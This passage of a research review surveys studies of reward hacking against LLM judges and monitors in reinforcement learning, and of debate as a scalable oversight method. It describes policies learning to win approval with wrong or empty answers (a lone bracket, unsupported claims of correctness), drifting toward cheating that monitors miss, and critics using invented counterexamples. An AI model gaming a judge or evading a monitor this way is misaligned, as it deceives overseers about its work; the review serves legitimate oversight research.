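| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the judge with the larger lead was hacked sooner, by a factor of 3.5 in the first pair (97.5% interval 2.4 to 5.1) and 1.9 in the second (1.2 to 3.0). Its plateau was also higher, by 0.40 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.57) and 0.32 (0.25 to 0.39) respectively. That judge also faced the smaller policy each time, but policy size had no consistent effect when the judge was the same. The smaller policy reached the halfway mark sooner against the 3B judge and later against the 7B judge.

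The evidence from all 12 combinations is weaker. The plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). The interval for the difference between these correlations is −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang concludes that the data cannot formally separate the two explanations. Neither the AUC nor the gap was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking.

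The plateau also depended on the judge's model family. Within each family the larger judge had a lower plateau, but among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

No combination raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points, and under the weakest OLMo judge the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. In four control runs that rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges came from their verdicts. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9) in the control runs, so it might not have improved much under any reward.

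### The blind test

Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC. On the first eight combinations, the best of eight new candidates was the *calibration slope*, which relates the judge's raw score to the chance that an answer is correct. Its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for Zhou's risk score and 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the formula and ran the 0.5B policy against three new judges, four times each, without looking at the results until the runs had finished.

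On the three new judges, the calibration slope's predictions of the plateau were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.10 for AUC. AUC also ranked the three judges correctly, while the slope got one of the three pairs wrong. The slope had been picked as the best of eight candidates on eight data points, so it was probably selected partly by luck. It also depends on how widely a judge's scores spread, which differs between model families. But the test doesn't establish that AUC is better, because a random guess would rank three judges correctly one time in six.

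The study tested only two small policies, so it cannot rule out a capability threshold above which a policy suddenly becomes much better at finding a judge's weaknesses. It also did not include a clear case of a judge weaker than its policy, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight. One judge had only 0.6 billion parameters against the policy's 1.5 billion, but it came from a different generation of models and solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%. That combination gave no evidence of a gap effect, but its plateau of 0.98 and the comparison judge's 0.97 were both close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

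### Exposure

AUC and the overall false-acceptance rate describe a judge as a whole, but they don't show which of its errors the policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* using 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket, the words "Thought process:" or an unsupported assurance that the answer is correct. Their judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare it with the policy's, but some still accepted certain empty answers on most problems.

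Training can reinforce an error only if the policy makes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-acceptance rate.

*Propensity* is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the error, and the false-acceptance rate here refers to that one kind of error. With 256 responses per step, exposure is the expected number of rewarded copies of the error in each step. One of their runs shows why both factors are needed:

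| Kind of empty answer | Propensity | False-acceptance rate | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority for being correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Exploited from step 60 |
| Claims to be provable, without a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | Not exploited |

The policy produced the first kind more than three times as often as the second, so the first kind earned more rewards. An audit of the judge alone would have rated the second kind as the greater danger.

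The main experiment had 36 runs with one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and seven judges. The policy naturally gave too few empty answers to study, only 19 in 174,760 responses. So in 33 of the runs, the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included all 14 kinds. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data, and these shares rotated between seeds. The researchers counted a kind as exploited when the share of responses that contained it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

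The policy exploited at least one kind in 12 runs. For the 24 runs with the four core judges, the last column below gives the probability that a kind the policy later exploited had a higher score than one it did not.

| Predictor | Identified the first exploited kind | Probability of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
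| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's static accuracy | Not applicable | 0.379 |

The 95% interval for exposure is 0.955 to 0.995, and its lead over the false-acceptance rate is 0.037 (0.020 to 0.055). The comparison with static accuracy is somewhat unfair, because each judge has a single accuracy figure, which cannot rank kinds of error within a run. But a value below 0.5 means the policy exploited the more accurate judges more often. One judge, fine-tuned to check mathematics, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, a weakness that hardly affects accuracy on ordinary answers.

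Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they seeded only two kinds of empty answer, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which kind would be exploited first in all six. In the other four, they blocked one kind by rule, and the predictions from exposure were correct in three.

The wrong prediction suggests that the score should account for how often the judge accepts answers overall. The judge accepted the predicted kind of answer 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers. GRPO rewards an answer only for beating its group's average, so the predicted kind had almost no advantage. A version of the score that subtracts the average acceptance rate did better on the 24 core runs (0.993), though it still picked the wrong kind in the same blocked run.

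The comparison within groups may also explain why difficulty mattered. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on problems that the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts, and none on problems it had solved five to seven times. In a group of eight where a share q of the answers earns the reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

This is about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of the answers and about 0.7 if it accepts 64%. The same accepted error therefore moves the policy much further on hard problems, where few honest answers compete with it. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which could account for some of the contrast.

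Exposure predicts only which kind of error spreads first. In six runs another kind spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first kind. Persuasive errors overtook correct answers in the same way in the earlier judge example.

The seeding limits what the results imply for ordinary training. Seeded examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3 to 4% in the six two-kind runs. The three control runs without seeded examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

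### Similar accuracy, different results in training

In the studies by Wang and Lyu, the judge supplied the entire reward. When a task has its own reward, developers can also use a judge as a monitor that penalizes suspected cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three tasks with flawed rewards: programming, medical advice and short biographies. The study ran each setting with ten random seeds, for 670 runs in total.

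Before the policy was trained on the programming task, four large judges correctly classified between 85% and 92% of a fixed set of responses as cheating or not. GLM 5.1 (85.2%) and Qwen3 235B (85.7%) were almost equal, but the policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems with the flaw removed, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although four judges are too few to establish a rule. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

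An experiment with simulated monitors suggests why accuracy was a poor guide. Wong and colleagues built these monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at improving performance. A policy can learn to exploit a real judge's errors because they follow patterns, but it can't do this with random errors because no kind of response makes them more likely.

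By the researchers' figures for the 90% monitor, successful cheating earned 3.5 points and a flagged response lost 3, so a cheating response earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran and 3 more for a correct solution, which the policy found about 35% of the time. With false alarms on 10% of honest attempts, the average was 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Honest work would therefore earn more than cheating as long as the monitor caught 90% of cheating. Against a real judge, a policy can shift towards the cheating that the judge misses, and the 90% catch rate then no longer holds.

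Accuracy also fell for judges that took no part in training. Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43% in three runs that it monitored. On the same responses, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 34% (95% interval 19 to 50), 33% (14 to 51) and 30% (12 to 48). The researchers caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have avoided this.

Other evidence on such transfer is mixed. Zhou had judges from three model families score the wrong answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The three judges accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. In Wang's study, wrong answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge too, but those that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly did. Errors may transfer more when they have already fooled a better judge. A second judge can therefore miss the same hacking, so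 it is no substitute for a gold score.

Zhou did find one change that made a large difference on GSM8K. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when the instructions merely told it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This works where the judge can solve the problem itself, but scalable oversight is meant for problems the judge often cannot solve.

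### Scores that leave nothing to learn

A judge can also fail as a source of reward without the policy exploiting it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the judge marked as met. The study used two policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, two judges with 3 and 20 billion, and four sets of test questions, which gave 16 comparisons for each change in how the judge was asked for verdicts. A 120-billion-parameter model graded the trained policies. The results are averages over repeated runs, with standard deviations.

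In one experiment, the judge either gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance, but in seven of the eight with the larger judge. The improvements were mostly small. One of the largest was from 0.557 ± 0.007 to 0.589 ± 0.014, and a smaller one was from 0.158 ± 0.014 to 0.164 ± 0.003. Yet the larger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, although the two accuracy figures are not fully comparable because only ratings earn partial credit for being close to the reference.

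Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of ratings to fewer tied scores. If all eight answers to a question receive the same reward, each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. They measure ties with the *tie rate*, the share of pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the *uniformity rate*, the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 54%, but the policy can still learn from the group because the rewards are not all equal.

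Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings. Asking the judge to assess every criterion in a single call, which takes less compute, usually raised it. In the worst case, the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the policy's score fell from 0.558 to 0.547 on one science test and from 0.516 to 0.494 on the other.

More ties don't always change a policy's test scores. When the 20-billion-parameter judge gave verdicts on medical answers without explaining them, the share of uniform groups for one policy rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, but its test scores barely changed, from 0.261 to 0.262 and from 0.321 to 0.323. The tie figures come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting, so they may not represent the other runs.

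This study did not measure judge hacking. A lower tie rate gives the policy more information about which answers the judge rates higher, including any it rates higher by mistake. A judge that gave every answer the same score would be impossible to hack, but training against it would achieve nothing.

### What each measurement misses

| Measured before training | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Accuracy or AUC on the policy's current answers | Rare errors that training will make common |
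| False-acceptance rate for a kind of error | How often the policy makes that error |
| Exposure | Errors that nobody has listed, and those that spread later |
| Tie rate | Whether the judge's distinctions are correct |

The studies seem to disagree about whether better judges are safer. Wang found that judges with a higher AUC had lower plateaus, but Lyu and Wong found that static accuracy was a poor guide to safety. One likely reason is that Wang's judges varied more in skill. Their AUC ran from 0.68 to 0.89, while most of Lyu's judges were between 93% and 99% accurate. Among judges that all do well, particular weaknesses may matter more than small differences in overall skill.

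The kind of error also differed between Wang's study and Lyu's. Wang's policies mostly won approval with ordinary wrong solutions, such as one that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The static test contained many errors like these, so its score reflected how the judge handled them. It contained almost none of the empty answers that Lyu's policies learned to give.

Zhou's risk score and Lyu's exposure are versions of the same calculation. The risk score groups all wrong answers together, with a propensity of 1 − accuracy. It therefore requires no list of known weaknesses, but it can miss a rare kind of error that the judge almost always accepts. Exposure can detect such an error only if someone has thought to look for it.

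Best-of-n selection can help with the search. Zhou found that a judge's approval also outpaced accuracy without any training, when the judge picked the best of several answers to programming and competition mathematics problems. Developers could therefore generate many answers to each question, keep the ones the judge rates highest and check those against a trusted measure. Like any best-of-n test, this would miss errors that the starting policy almost never makes.

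## Debate with selected rather than trained arguments

A critic that points out errors could stop some answers from fooling a judge. Most evidence on debate comes from static tests, in which the debaters were not optimized against the judge. A newer approach selects the solutions and arguments that do best with the judge, which applies some optimization pressure without training.

### The record up to 2024

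Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, trace debate's mixed record back to two studies that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. People wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to QuALITY questions, and judges who had not read the whole story evaluated them. Neither one round of arguments nor a second round of replies made the judges more accurate.

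*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more success, also with human debaters. According to the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they were recruited from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not, and judges did better after a debate than after consultancy. The judges began with no strong opinion on the question, so the study did not test whether debate can overcome a prior belief.

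Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and selected their arguments by best-of-n, keeping those that a judge model rated most persuasive. Again, only the debaters could read the story. With the most persuasive debaters, non-expert human judges answered correctly 88% of the time.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, mainly used prompted models as debaters and weaker models as judges. They added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, so some of the earlier benefit may have come from debaters quoting a text that the judge could not see. They also noted that their study gave no direct evidence about debate as a training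 method.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Two 2026 papers examine when debate works, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues) and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal). *When does debate help a weak judge?* studies tasks where the judge sees the whole problem, and extends the team's earlier work on code and logic to mathematics. In its protocol, a strong model proposes a solution, the same model then acts as critic, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The critic may agree with the proposer.

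They score the judge by *macro-F1*. Each of the two classes, correct solutions and wrong ones, has its own F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts for a class that are right, and recall is the share of that class that the judge identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, right and wrong solutions. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

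| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence (consultancy) | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
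| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, and debate did better in five of the eight rows. But a developer who trains without debate would probably show the judge the solution alone, and full debate clearly beats that baseline in only four rows. In the gpt-oss maths row, the proposer's defence of its own solution misled the judge, and debate only reversed that effect. Replies after the first critique added little in any row.

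Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In their earlier paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they read transcripts from the five code and logic pairings. The judges that benefited had checked the solution themselves in 78 to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. With just five pairings, they present these conditions as a hypothesis.

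Where debate worked in that paper, it lowered the judge's false-acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and left false rejections about the same. Policies exploit false acceptances in training, so this is a useful improvement. But the judges may have relied too much on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. If so, the critic would in effect be the overseer in training, and a proposer could earn its reward by fooling it.

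A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post objected that letting the critic agree makes the method "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and that macro-F1 might favour debate. The researchers accepted the first point and answered the second by reporting that plain accuracy also rose in all five successful cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. Nobody rewarded these critics for winning, so the results don't show how a judge would cope with a critic that had learned to win.

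### Human and AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested the effect of prior beliefs, which the 2023 study had left out. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair in three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

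Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The debate group had started 10 points lower, so it finished only 8.8 points ahead. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges started far above the human participants, so their scores had less room to rise and more room to fall.

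To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also wrote true or false beliefs into the AI judges' instructions. Debate slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when its assigned belief was true (from 91.4% to 93.4%) and lowered it when the belief was false (from 13.1% to 8.1%). Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more, raising its overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. However, a model that sticks to a belief from its instructions may be following them, which is different from a person failing to change their mind.

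An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found the opposite ranking of people and models. After debates on controversial factual claims, AI judges that played human personas were right 78.5% of the time and human judges 70.1%. It is therefore too early to conclude that people judge debates better than models do. The warning from Carro and colleagues about fully automated training still matters, because some AI judges in their study got worse after reading a debate, and training needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

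### Best-of-n with two players

In the studies by Elasky and Carro, the debaters' arguments came from prompting alone. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several arguments, adds some of the optimization pressure of training, and repeating it with a different protocol takes much less compute than retraining.

Khan and Kenton both used best-of-n, but only to choose arguments for answers that were already fixed, and they measured judge accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight protocol. A slide deck from a 2023 alignment workshop describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers optimized Claude 2 debaters with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78%, but the researchers had also trained the judge,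 so the figures don't isolate the effect of selection.

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment applied selection to the solutions themselves and measured proposer accuracy. Their method has four steps:

1. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, it also writes 20 rebuttals of each critique.
2. A weaker judge reads each exchange and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
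3. For each solution, the critic's side favours the critiques that leave the lowest scores. The weighted average of the scores is the solution's value.
4. The proposer's side favours the solutions with the highest values. Proposer accuracy is the share of the weight that falls on correct solutions.

The weights come from a formula. If N outputs are ranked from worst (1) to best (N) for the player choosing, and the player keeps the best of n random draws, the output with rank k has the probability

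(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The same pool therefore gives results for any n, and the researchers can vary the pressure on the proposer and critic separately. Building the pool is expensive, though. The longest version takes more than 52,000 debater calls and costs about $500 per question.

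### A tree with two solutions and two critiques

Suppose solution A is correct and solution B is wrong, but the judge, reading each alone, gives A a score of 0.70 and B a score of 0.80. With N = 2 and n = 2, the formula gives the proposer a 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4 probability of choosing B, the higher-scoring solution. Selection therefore lowers the proposer's accuracy from 50%, which a random choice would achieve, to 25%.

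Each solution now gets two critiques. Both critiques of A are weak and leave it with scores of 0.66 and 0.60. One critique of B is vague and leaves it at 0.76, but the other gives an input on which B fails and leaves it at 0.20. If the critic picks at random, A averages 0.63 and B averages 0.48. A now has the higher average, so the proposer chooses it three times in four, and accuracy rises to 75%.

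A critic that keeps the better of two draws uses its more damaging critique with probability 3/4. The values become

- A: 3/4 × 0.60 + 1/4 × 0.66 = 0.615
- B: 3/4 × 0.20 + 1/4 × 0.76 = 0.34

The gap is wider, but A was already ahead and best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so optimizing the critic leaves accuracy at 75%.

Different scores can change this result. If the two critiques of B left it with scores of 0.96 and 0.40, the random critic would give B an average of 0.68, and the proposer would still prefer it. The optimized critic would lower B to 0.54, below A's 0.615, raising accuracy from 25% to 75%. An optimized critic can also reduce accuracy. Suppose B's scores are again 0.76 and 0.20, but A's are 0.90 and 0.10. The critique that leaves A with 0.10 is an invented counterexample that the judge believes. The random critic would still put A ahead, by 0.50 to 0.48. The optimized critic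 would use the invented counterexample more often and lower A to 0.30, below B's 0.34, so accuracy would fall from 75% to 25%.

### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

The main experiments used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of its attempts. The questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids; and miniF2F-Lean, theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals, and Qwen3.6-35B judged them. Other experiments used two other debaters and two other judges.

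| Task | Selection on the judge's score alone | With a critic added | With a rebuttal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Approval rose, accuracy fell | Approval fell, accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy rose further | Accuracy rose further |
| miniF2F-Lean | Signs of judge hacking | Approval fell, accuracy rose | Approval rose, accuracy fell |

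Selecting solutions against the judge alone had opposite effects on programming problems and puzzles, even though the judge and solver were the same. Adding the critic reversed the decline on programming problems. This is better evidence for training than a rise in judge accuracy would be, because it shows that the critic changed which solutions were selected.

Longer exchanges also use more computation, which could have explained the gains. When Gould and colleagues let the proposer think for as many tokens as the critique and rebuttal would have used, debate was still better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate.

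Optimizing the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three tasks. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers distinguished two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, because it made the estimate of each solution's value less noisy. Favouring the most damaging critiques added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Much of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from having several critiques rather than from the contest between the players.

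The null result is weak evidence against optimizing critics in general. Heavier selection puts more weight on fewer critiques, so the estimates get noisier where an effect should be largest. Sonnet also wrote the critiques without a hidden scratchpad, so they often listed several false flaws before a real one, which made the judge suspicious of the critics.

The average also hides differences between questions. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, because the judge gave its least favourable scores to critiques with a numerical counterexample. On another question, the critic could not find a working counterexample, and optimizing it lowered accuracy.

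In one case, the judge rewarded a helpful critique for a confident counterexample without checking it properly. The problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every vertex of a tree, and the wrong solution used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), where N is the number of arms and M their length. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. The winning critique gave 4 as the correct answer, and the judge's score for the solution dropped to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The critique was right that the formula fails but wrong about the answer. A weaker critique used the same case, wrongly gave 6 as the answer, and left the solution with a score of 0.59. A critic could also use confident but wrong counterexamples against correct solutions.

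### Necessary but not sufficient?

Gould and colleagues think success under selection is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with the same protocol and task. There is good reason to think it is not sufficient. By the formula from the 2022 scaling laws, best-of-10 moves a policy by at most 1.4 nats and best-of-20 by about 2, and training can move it much further. Some of the critic curves were already starting to bend downwards at this modest selection pressure.

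Selection also misses tricks that the starting model almost never uses. If one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge, the 1,400 solutions for 28 questions have a 13% chance of including it. A training run with 256 responses per step would produce it about eight times in 300 steps, even if the trick never became more common.

Even when selection finds such a trick, the search starts over on the next question. Training changes one set of weights that the policy uses for every question, so a trick that earns reward on one programming problem can spread to all the others. For example, the empty answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, such as a single bracket, worked on many different problems. The Arcadia researchers say their method cannot study such "universal judge-hacking".

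It is less clear that success under selection is necessary. Best-of-n chooses after the judge has scored every solution, so it can exploit errors that follow no pattern. A trained policy has to write its answer before it is scored, so it could not exploit the random errors of Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors. Best-of-n would have picked the wrong answers that those monitors happened to approve. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper similarly said that best-of-n is a little like giving a consultant a perfect model of the judge.

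Training can also teach skills that selection cannot. If all 50 solutions to a problem are wrong, selection can't produce a correct one, but a policy might learn what it needs from other problems. Similarly, Sonnet could only sometimes compute a counterexample as a critic, and practice might make it more reliable. Training the critic might therefore help even in a protocol where optimizing it by selection did nothing. A failure under selection doesn't rule a protocol out, but it is a reason to look for the judge's error and ask whether a policy could learn to reproduce it.

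The researchers expect the direction of their curves to carry over to training better than the heights. They rely on the similarity that Gao and colleagues found between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues studied a single policy with a fixed reward model. When a critic is learning at the same time, the proposer's reward changes during training, and the similarity may not hold.

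## Training models to win debates

Unlike best-of-n selection, debate training updates the debaters' weights after every batch of debates, so the proposer and critic adapt to the judge and to each other. Based on game theory, supporters of debate expect this to make answers more honest.

### The equilibrium argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which neither debater has to defend an assigned answer, and both may give the same one. Its argument rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose that two honest players each win half their debates against each other, as do two liars, and that a liar beats an honest opponent with probability p. If p is below 50%, a player does better by being honest whatever the opponent does, so honesty is the only *equilibrium*, a state in which neither player can gain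 by changing strategy alone. If p is above 50%, lying is the only equilibrium, for the same reason. Training pushes both players towards whatever wins, and because p depends on the judge, the judge affects whether that is honesty or lying.

An opponent can also greatly reduce the judge's work. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2²⁰ (about a million), which the judge has no time to do. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the critic points to it. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After 20 halvings they are disputing a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

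Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, can solve any problem in PSPACE by watching perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The critic in the example has to know which half contains the error, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops that assumption. In its games, the player who argues for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when it can use only strategies computable in a limited time. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that the debaters must write out the full argument in a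 form that people could check, so they can no longer save effort by examining only the disputed step.

### Conditions that training must meet

These proofs assume the best possible play, which a trained model can only approach. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the equilibrium would still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but call this "far from a solid argument". If a critic refutes most lies but overlooks one kind, training rewards the proposer for learning to tell that kind.

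The judge must be able to settle whatever claim the debate ends on. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may be able to check each step of a long debate without being able to follow the whole.

The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Giving both the same weights mostly solves this, but whoever speaks last can still make a claim that the other has no chance to answer. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters make their statements simultaneously, or running two debates with the order reversed in the second.

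Training must also be stable. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose their skill at exposing lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that has started lying again. If the reward depends only on winning, a debater that is behind also has an incentive to make wild claims, because a heavy defeat is penalized no more than a narrow one. Scoring debates by margin would weaken that incentive.

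The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a frozen judge and avoided most of these difficulties. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. An honest player and a lying player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and each searched thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. Its accuracy after a debate was 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit at the start. The players' searches put heavy optimization pressure on the judge, but neither player could fake a pixel. Language models can invent quotations and counterexamples, so their judges face kinds of deception that this game ruled out.

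### Debaters with assigned answers

The first successful experiment in training language models to debate measured the judge's accuracy rather than the quality of the debaters' answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and assigned each debater an answer to defend. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with a form of DPO, using speeches from debates between copies of the same model. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

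Training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge unopposed brought no clear improvement.

Refutation seems to have contributed little to the gain. The judge was right in 77% of debates across all stages of training, and 75% of the time when it read side-by-side arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's case. Single-turn debates, which left no chance to reply, gave results as good as two-turn debates. Training more clearly changed the debaters' use of evidence, and they quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Their skill also carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, better than the consultants' skill did, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge. Because the experimenters chose the answers, the study could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

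### The DeepMind experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026, tests that. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model supplies the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition whose answers are whole numbers. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

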